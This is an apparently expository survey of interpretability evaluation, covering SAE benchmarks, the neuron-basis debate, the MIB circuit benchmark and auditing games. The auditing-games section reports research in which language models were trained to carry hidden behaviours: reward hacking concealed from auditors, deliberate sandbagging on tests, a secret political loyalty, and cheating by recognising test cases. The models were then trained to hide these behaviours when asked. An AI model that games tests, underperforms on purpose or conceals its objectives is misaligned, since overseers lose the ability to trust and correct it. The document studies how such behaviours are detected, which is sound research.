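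The clearest case was the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the activations from its first few features alone, and also from a series of larger groups that each contain the previous one. The smallest group doesn't include the specialised features, so its general features have to represent the cases that specialised ones would otherwise cover. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than other designs on the trade-off curve, so a researcher who relied on the curve would have rejected them. But they were much better at keeping concepts separate, and this advantage grew with the size of the SAE.

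*SAEBench* compares SAEs with one another. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other methods, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, open models from Google. For steering, each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model gave every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the final score was the harmonic mean:

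score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. For concept detection, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over the four layers:

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | 0.741 | not tested |
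| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Classifier that sees only which words occur | not applicable | 0.914 |

Difference in means, the averaging method from the flattery example, beat the SAEs at both tasks, even though *AxBench* took its concepts from the labels of SAE features, which should have favoured the SAEs. Asking the model to mention the concept steered it far better than either method.

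The last three rows suggest that much of the failure at detection came from the labels. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A classifier that uses only the words scores about the same.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) in effect tested whether SAEs add anything to existing methods. They trained probes on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, they picked the most promising probe from a set of standard methods, then repeated the selection with SAE-based probes added to the set. They tested conditions where SAEs seemed most likely to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. SAE probes beat the standard ones on some datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement.

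Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put a lot of work into SAEs, so its negative results carried particular weight. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported using probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They hoped that a probe based on a few clean SAE features would handle unfamiliar kinds of request better than an ordinary probe on the raw activations. The ordinary probe did very well on both familiar and unfamiliar requests, while the SAE probes were clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training SAEs specially on chat data closed about half the gap. The team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs.

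All four tests appeared within a few months of each other, after a year in which researchers had mainly compared SAEs with other SAEs. Retrieval researchers had at least used weak baselines, while SAE researchers often had no outside baseline. The field changed direction quickly once someone supplied one. The shared benchmark MIB also found SAE features no better than plain neurons at locating causal variables.

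### Replies from defenders

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that these tests measure the wrong thing. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests already knows the concept and can collect examples of it, so a probe suits the task. But a researcher studying why certain headlines attract more clicks has no concept to train a probe on, and an SAE can supply thousands of candidates.

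The distinction fits most of the evidence. DeepMind's team found SAEs fairly helpful for noticing flaws in a dataset, which is a kind of discovery. But Kantamneni and colleagues tried using SAEs to find misleading patterns and poor-quality data, and simple methods without SAEs did about as well. Discovery is also harder to benchmark, because nobody has a list of the unknown concepts that a method should have found.

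In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer a narrower reply, about steering. They point out that the features that respond to a concept are often not the ones that make a model talk about it. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with supervised methods. But even three times the *AxBench* average would be about 0.5, well below prompting.

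SAEs are still around. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, lists SAEs for recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and a set from Alibaba. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a desktop tool built on SAEs, but the start-up announced in a February 2026 note that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API.

### Neurons without an autoencoder

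*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that the neurons in a model's MLP layers, which process each position in a text separately, form as sparse a basis as SAE features. A circuit built from these neurons therefore needs no more parts than one built from features. Arora, Wu and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each neuron affected the output. Their result challenges one reason for accepting an SAE's errors, which was that its features seemed to be much better units for describing a circuit.

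On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city, for example going from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Small groups of neurons carried out individual steps, such as finding the state, and steering those groups could change the answer.

This removes an advantage of SAEs without showing that every neuron is interpretable on its own. It is also less independent of the earlier criticism than it looks, because Aryaman Arora and Zhengxuan Wu were also lead authors on *AxBench*.

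*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output. An MLP neuron multiplies its fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the model's running state. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output serves the same function in both cases, but the subjects that activate it appear unrelated, and an automated description of its inputs does not mention John.

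Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This figure does not depend on Goodfire, but it does not measure how many topics make a neuron fire.

Shone and Dunlap also tested the usefulness of neurons on tasks like those SAEs had done badly on. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The detection result resembles the one for SAEs, but neurons require no extra training. Meeting the standard set by *AxBench* would still require comparing neurons with prompting.

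### The cat, the car and the V shape

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that researchers can study most neurons directly and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the example that made the idea famous.

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, Chris Olah and others presented it in 2020 as a neuron that mixes unrelated things. Cammarata now says that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because a clever enough observer can find something in common between almost any two things. If the neuron detects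 V shapes, it should also respond to pointed objects other than cats and cars, as it does to pool tables.

Cammarata also has experimental evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. When he improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have had more of these mixed neurons. Instead they had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car. The weakness of this evidence is that Cammarata himself judges which neurons count as interpretable.

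He proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the mixing that remains. In this process, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether this counts as one function or two depends on how much weight one gives to the neuron's history.

### From 1.7% to 90%

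Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, attracted the most attention. In preliminary audits, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. He contrasts this with 1.7% in a project he started at OpenAI in 2023.

The older figure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and others. They had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and write a short description of the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each word of other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, 5,203 (1.7%) scored above 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, the description accounts for about half the variation in activation (0.7² = 0.49). The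 scoring passages included some that activated the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, only 732 neurons (0.2%) scored above 0.7.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, GPT-2 XL | Cammarata, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted | all 307,200 neurons | a random sample of 500 neurons | neuron poles, in preliminary audits |
| Condition for success | a description predicts activations with a correlation above 0.7 | one main meaning | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
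| Share | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The middle column, from the Hindustan Times article, is the most useful for comparison because it uses the old model. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain a rise from 1.7% to 70%. The newer model can't explain it either. The remaining explanations are better tools and an easier condition, and we can't separate their effects using only these two figures.

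A neuron can easily fail the old condition and meet the new one. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that fires weakly for other voyages. Suppose its activations are 9 and 7 on two passages about the Titanic, 6, 6 and 5 on three about other ships, and 0 on three about cookery. The description "the Titanic" predicts high activations for the first two and zero for the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual activations is 0.66, so the neuron would have counted as unexplained in 2023, but it meets the 2026 condition because it has one main job with related offshoots.

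The unit of counting also changed, to the pole, which is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. An MLP neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two signals, and the product can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron that fires positively for ships and negatively for tax law has two clean poles, though few people would say it has a single meaning. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles.

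Counting every pole equally can also mislead, as the DeepMind team had warned about average scores for SAE features. In a hypothetical case, 96 understood poles are each active on 1% of words, and 4 unexplained poles are each active on half of them. On average, a word activates 0.96 understood poles and 2 unexplained ones, so about two thirds of the activity is unexplained even though 96% of the poles are understood. The percentage of understood poles does not rule out such a case.

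Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is treated as a single thing. He doesn't think a single score is very important, and he had removed the number from a draft, but early reviewers felt lost without it. Reviewers in machine translation had likewise asked for BLEU.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers measurements that depend less on judging what counts as one job. They come from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so they neither confirm nor refute the 90%. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This partly justifies the focus on strong activations in Cammarata's estimate.

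They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, another model could tell passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text is seldom about the subject a neuron responds to. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could possibly repair. This test is closer to the 2023 one because it requires predicting activations word by word, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

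### The critics

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. His team had published the negative results on SAEs, so he has little reason to defend the method.

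His other objection would hold even if every neuron had one clear function. A model computes with combinations of neurons, and a neuron that looks harmless could contribute to a harmful plan when it fires together with others. A complete list of descriptions of single neurons would not reveal this. The circuits that Arora and colleagues found are a partial answer, though each covers one narrow task.

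*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on LessWrong, praises the detail of both Goodfire publications and points out that the research was originally meant to explain and predict what models do in unforeseen situations. Researchers base their descriptions of neurons on the texts they happened to feed the model. Good predictions on ordinary text may therefore be weak evidence about a neuron's role in unusual cases, which matter most for safety.

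Others were far more enthusiastic. An anonymous OpenAI employee wrote that people may come to see the essay as a major moment in the history of science. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, so praise from OpenAI's staff is weak evidence.

### An observation kept, an explanation withdrawn

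Neuron 4e:55 is a good test case for what it means for a field to retain a result. The 2020 observation that it responds to both cats and cars has held up. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), an article on a news aggregator, Cammarata revised his essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects both, with the V shape as the feature they share.

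Cammarata has withdrawn the explanation. The 2020 paper supported superposition with a different part of the same network, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

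Researchers had good reason to separate the observation that a neuron responds to several things from the explanation that superposition causes it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already listed three other possible causes. For example, a network might have no more concepts than neurons but store each concept across several of them, much as a position on a map can be described with diagonal axes instead of north and east. Every neuron would then respond to several concepts without any superposition. Experiments with tiny artificial networks had also shown that superposition can occur, and reinterpreting one neuron in InceptionV1 does not overturn that result. Neither settles whether superposition is common in large language models.

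Later researchers relied more on the explanation, superposition, than on the observation. Superposition was the main argument for training SAEs, but SAE scores kept rising whether or not it was true. The trade-off curve could not have exposed a mistake in the theory, because it measures how well an SAE reconstructs activations, and using it assumes that they need disentangling. The usefulness tests of 2025 did not expose one either, because SAEs could be clumsy tools even if the theory was correct.

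Cammarata reinterpreted the neuron after looking at it again. According to HeadTopics, he told *MIT Technology Review* that he noticed the V shape in about five seconds, after thousands of hours spent studying the model. The model was public throughout, so anyone could have made the same check. Other researchers can also test his new explanation by running the model on images of cars without a pointed outline and of V shapes drawn on a blank page.

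## Testing interpretability methods on shared tasks: circuits and planted behaviours

Interpretability has two kinds of shared task that come close to the common task framework. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), researchers compete to locate the parts of a language model that carry out a known task. In auditing games, they try to discover a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and hidden.

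Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *MIB* (2025) because researchers were comparing new methods with old ones through improvised evaluations, which made real advances hard to recognise. They call a benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field". With theirs, they claim that interpretability should locate mechanisms and concepts precisely and confirm them with causal experiments.

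### How MIB scores a circuit

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of MIB's circuit track, in which entrants rank a model's connections by their importance to a task. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and answering school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to a version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Entrants upload their circuits, and the organisers score them on a private test set. For the name task, this set contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

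The name task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". To test a circuit, the organisers run the model on this sentence but replace the signals on every connection outside the circuit with signals from a counterfactual sentence, for example one in which Mary gives the apple. They then measure the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John":

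faithfulness = (difference with the circuit − difference with no circuit) / (difference with the whole model − difference with no circuit)

Suppose two methods each produce a small and a large candidate circuit for a model whose normal logit difference is 3. Replacing every connection changes the difference to −3, because the model now gives "John" the higher logit.

| Connections kept | Method A: logit difference | Method A: faithfulness | Method B: logit difference | Method B: faithfulness |
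|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 9 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Method A's larger circuit has a faithfulness of (9 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 2. It gives "Mary" a larger lead over "John" than the whole model does because it leaves out connections that favour "John".

MIB turns each series of circuits into two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. For method A, taking the average height of the curve over each interval:

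CPR = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.40

CMD = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50

Method B has a CPR of 0.95 and a CMD of 0.05, so A scores better on CPR and B scores better on CMD. Arad and colleagues think CPR suits researchers who want to find the parts that make a model do a task well, while CMD suits those who want to explain what the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

### The first ranking and the 2025 competition

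Measuring a connection's importance exactly requires replacing its signal and rerunning the model, which is slow when there are many connections. Most methods instead estimate the effect from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does this for all connections at once. EAP-IG improves the estimate by averaging gradients along a path between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does for saliency maps. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, had or tied for the highest CPR among the original methods on 7 of the 11 combinations of model and task.

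BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, then ran a competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. These are the best CPR scores on the private test set:

| Model and task | Best original method | Best new entry |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| Qwen-2.5, names | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| Gemma-2, names | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| Llama-3.1, names | 2.08 | 2.39 |
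| Llama-3.1, arithmetic | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1, multiple choice | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Gemma-2, easy science | 1.70 | 1.63 |

The new entries won on five of the nine combinations they attempted, and nobody entered the other two. Some wins are slight, such as the 0.03 lead on multiple choice, which was measured on a private test set of only 50 questions.

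All five wins built on earlier methods. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a slower method that took EAP-IG's scores as its starting point. Another team kept EAP-IG's scores but chose the connections more carefully, discarding any that helped on some samples and hurt on others. These look like the additive gains that document retrieval often lacked, although combining methods did not always help. With Qwen on the multiple-choice questions, the plain average of EAP and the two EAP-IG versions scored 0.79, while EAP-IG-inputs alone scored 1.16.

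On CMD, EAP-IG-inputs already scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on names and arithmetic, so the new entries could improve on it by at most 0.02. The careful selection that did well elsewhere scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama, worse than the original EAP's 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is a clear winner and that the best one depends on the metric.

On Gemma's name task, EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. If faithfulness averages 3.2, its average distance from 1 is at least 2.2, so the two scores must come from different series of circuits. A method could therefore top both rankings without having found one circuit that is good in both ways.

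### Finding a variable inside a model

In MIB's second track, entrants look for a causal variable, a quantity the model supposedly computes on its way to an answer. When it adds 13 and 25, for example, it may compute whether to carry a one. If an entrant has found this variable, replacing its value with the one from 17 + 25 should change the model's answer from 38 to 48. An entry consists of a function that rewrites activations as features, together with the features that are supposed to hold the variable. Its score is the percentage of test examples on which the swap produces the predicted output.

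These are scores for Llama-3.1, averaged over its layers. The last two rows are entries from the 2025 competition.

| Method | Continent of a city | Carry in addition | Position of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 54 | 77 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 47 | 66 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 38 | 58 |
| The whole activation | 53 | 35 | 46 |
| Orthogonal projection | 84 | 53 | not entered |
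| Nonlinear featuriser | 83 | not entered | 81 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions in activation space that fit the variable. "Neuron" here means any single number in an activation, not just the MLP neurons that Cammarata studied.

SAE features scored below plain neurons on all 12 combinations of model and variable for which MIB has both results. If each method may use its best layer, SAE features score higher on three of the 12, by one point each. The comparison is fair because the same procedure, which learns what to swap, selected both the neurons and the SAE features. The SAE also had the advantage of a large pretrained dictionary, but it did not help.

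The two new entries, both from one team, added nonlinear functions to DAS. They beat DAS by 8 to 12 points on facts about cities, but only one was entered for the carry variable, and it scored a point lower than DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear function can be flexible enough to construct a variable the model never computes, so the score could rise while the explanation became false. Researchers had earlier met the same problem with probes, which can memorise a property instead of reading it from the model.

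### The 2026 entries

Researchers kept using MIB after the competition. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues' paper on neurons replaced the gradient rule in MIB's two best attribution methods. The next month, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reported a new method that scored comparably to EAP and EAP-IG.

A much larger jump followed in September, when Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) introduced MAttr in *Matryoshka attribution*. The method learns a score for each part of the model. At every training step, it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring parts, and replaces the rest with counterfactual values. It then adjusts the scores to make the model favour the original answer more strongly. Because k varies during training, the final scores provide a circuit of every size. Arora and colleagues report that MAttr came first on the official leaderboard, averaging 5.6 on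 the private test set against 1.95 for the runner-up.

A series of circuits that behaved exactly like the whole model would have a CPR of about 1. Most of the 5.6 therefore comes from circuits that favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. MAttr's training maximises the logit difference, from which MIB computes CPR. The translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT was similarly trained on the metrics later used to rank it.

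Arora and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in CPR. Very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide low faithfulness at others, and large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from the part of the curve where circuits contain more than half the model. They therefore introduced a second metric, which counts how often a circuit's output favours the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. MAttr also did well on this metric, although integrated gradients did slightly better for some kinds of circuit.

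In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared MAttr's published circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on MIB's public test data. They summed 1 − CMD over 12 combinations, and JuntaLearner scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 while MAttr scored 1.0. But when they capped faithfulness at 1 and gave more weight to small circuits, MAttr beat JuntaLearner. MAttr's small circuits evidently recovered the behaviour well but also pushed faithfulness above 1. The test used circuits made of whole components, whereas the winning leaderboard entry ranked individual connections, so the result may not carry over exactly to that entry.

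The hydra in the title refers to a model's ability to compensate when a researcher disables some of its components. In GPT-2, certain attention heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if these main heads are disabled. Disabling each group separately gives an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups, which ranks them in the wrong order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues correct this by holding other components at their original values so that they can't compensate. The main heads then have an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

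They also propose scoring a circuit by how much removing it damages the task, minus the damage to other tasks. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner with one fixed setting per model scored 0.65 for damage to the task and 0.48 after the subtraction. A much simpler baseline, which disables one attention head at a time and measures the effect, scored 0.64 and 0.47. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is speed on the largest model, where it took about 15 minutes instead of 97.

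Success on MIB also may not carry over to other tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with an older method, ACDC, on a different task, using circuits the same size as ACDC's. For the four larger models in the study, EAP-IG's circuits reached only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's reached 79% to 99%. MIB includes only model-task combinations on which the model is right at least 75% of the time. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses MIB's data to test whether circuits also explain a model's errors, such as the 122 of 586 difficult science questions that Llama gets wrong.

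### Networks with a known mechanism

A faithful circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the mechanism the model uses. Researchers can't check for this in ordinary language models, whose true mechanisms are unknown, so they have built networks whose mechanisms they chose themselves.

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, a program might report, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are x. One component can mark every x with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head can then average the marks up to and including the current position. For the text "axxb", the outputs are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Because the compiler places each step in a particular component, the correct circuit is known and can be used to check submitted answers.

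The obvious objection is that no training process would produce such a network. A compiler can give each quantity a separate location, whereas a trained network may spread one quantity over many neurons or mix several in one. A method could therefore find every circuit in a compiled network and still fail on a trained one.

*InterpBench* (2024) answers part of this objection with 85 networks that are trained but still follow circuits from Tracr. The training procedure runs a compiled network and a trainable one on the same two inputs. It copies the value of one component of the compiled network from the first input's run into the second, does the same with the corresponding part of the trainable network, and adjusts the trainable network until the two outputs agree. It also discourages components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Another network contains a simplified version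 of the circuit researchers had proposed for GPT-2's name task.

The weights now come from training, but the networks are still small. The one for the name task has six layers with four attention heads each. The training procedure also suppresses any influence from outside the intended circuit, so these networks are unlikely to develop the unplanned backups that make GPT-2 hard to analyse. Failure on InterpBench is therefore stronger evidence against a method than success is in its favour.

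MIB includes InterpBench's name-task network, so we can compare the two kinds of score. When the circuit is known, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen part of the circuit above a randomly chosen part outside it.

| Method | Score on the known circuit | CMD on GPT-2, names |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with average values as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
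| EAP with counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The second method recovered the known circuit better than EAP-IG-inputs did, but its CMD was worse on 10 of the 11 combinations with ordinary models. The differences on the known circuit are small and come from a single artificial network. Still, either the known-circuit scores favour the wrong method for finding faithful circuits in real models, or faithfulness is a poor guide to the true circuit, and these results don't establish which. None of the new circuit entries in the 2025 competition has a score on the known circuit.

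Some researchers skip the artificial networks and treat circuits from earlier papers as the correct answer. *IBCircuit* (2026) tested its method this way on GPT-2. It outperformed the baselines on the name task but did worse than ACDC on a task about comparing numbers. If the earlier researchers missed a component, a better method loses points for finding it, just as a new search method can lose points on an old TREC collection.

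### Auditing games

A shared task can also use a planted behaviour instead of a planted circuit. In an auditing game, the organisers train a model to behave in some undesirable way and challenge teams to find out what the behaviour is. The organisers therefore know the correct answer, and teams may use any method their access to the model allows.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers, and they trained it further to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. In another game, described in *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025), the models' outputs alone were not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests.

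The human teams in these games can play only once, because they then know the answer. With only a handful of teams and one model, it is also hard to tell which tools helped. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead of human teams and 56 models instead of one. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and uniformly positive feedback for researchers from Anthropic, the AI company that employs several of the co-authors.

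Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on 3,000 conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so they trained them not to. They used either supervised fine-tuning on answers that reveal nothing or a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions and produced models that confessed less. Combining the two planting methods with the two concealment methods for each of 14 behaviours gave 56 models.

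In each experiment, the investigating agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and a language model decides whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each tool.

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas white-box tools read or change its activations. One black-box tool let the agent give the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another had the model write the user's next message, and a third, called prefilling, let the agent choose the first words of the model's answer. In the scaffolded version of each tool, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results together.

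| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, not scaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, a method that decodes the model's intermediate predictions, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same training against confession, they changed success by less than a point. On the two groups with KTO training, they lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points. The four groups are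 the same size, so the gains and losses almost cancel across all 56 models.

Honesty steering accounts for much of that poor average. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, so the agent wasted effort on false leads. The other four tools average about three points above ordinary chat. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs helped little on any group of models.

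### Evidence that the agent didn't use

SAEs clearly helped in at least one case, which is obscured by the average. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with it. With an SAE, the agent succeeded in 8 attempts, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about particular laws. It did better still with activation oracles, succeeding in 14 attempts, and with scaffolded prefilling, succeeding in 15. This was also one of 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop the tools, so the SAE's success is weaker evidence than success on an unfamiliar model would be.

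In another case, the SAE found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which are closely related to the cheating, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it also affects black-box tools. In two thirds of the attempts where the plain text-completion tool was available, the agent never used it.

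A failure may therefore be due to the agent rather than the tool, and a stronger agent might change the ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026. However, Sheshadri and colleagues helped the white-box tools by removing incoherent features from the SAE's output before the agent saw it, because the raw output was too long and noisy to use.

As with planted circuits, it is unclear whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of attempts with the easier document-trained models. These models had learned from documents about their own behaviour, and the tool made them write similar text, so it probably recovered some of the training material. On conversation-trained models with KTO training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future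 model that develops a bad behaviour nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues add that the narrow training used to plant behaviours can leave unusually readable traces in a model's activations, which should favour interpretability tools.

The scoring also gives no credit to an agent that reports any fault the model had before it was trained further. Each agent gets ten guesses, which makes it easier to hit a common fault such as flattery than an unusual one. The models and the list of behaviours are public, so AuditBench has no hidden test set like MIB's.

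### An internal account or a useful discovery

MIB tests how well researchers can locate the parts of a model that produce a known behaviour, while AuditBench tests whether they can discover an unknown behaviour by any method. AuditBench can therefore compare interpretability with methods that don't examine the model's internals, as AxBench did for steering. Prompting did better than interpretability in both cases. MIB offers no such comparison because prompting can't identify which connections in a model contribute to a behaviour.

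An SAE pointed to the right subject for both the anti-regulation model and the cheating programmer, but only the first audit succeeded, so AuditBench gives credit only for that one. A benchmark that scored evidence about the model's internal features would have given the SAE some credit in both cases.

The reverse happened with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, which the agent exposed without help from any of the white-box tools. When the agent made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories and found the favouritism in 14 of 16 attempts on the conversation-trained version. That counts as a full success on AuditBench, and an auditor who wanted to know whether the model was safe to release would agree. It would score nothing on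 MIB, because the agent had not identified which parts of the network produced the favouritism.

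## Brain-Score: a leaderboard in a science that seeks explanations

Neuroscientists who study vision have much the same task as interpretability researchers. They can record what happens inside a system that recognises objects, and they want to explain how it recognises them. Since 2018 they have had a public leaderboard, Brain-Score, which ranks artificial neural networks partly by how well their activations predict neural activity in monkeys' brains.

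### How a network gets its score

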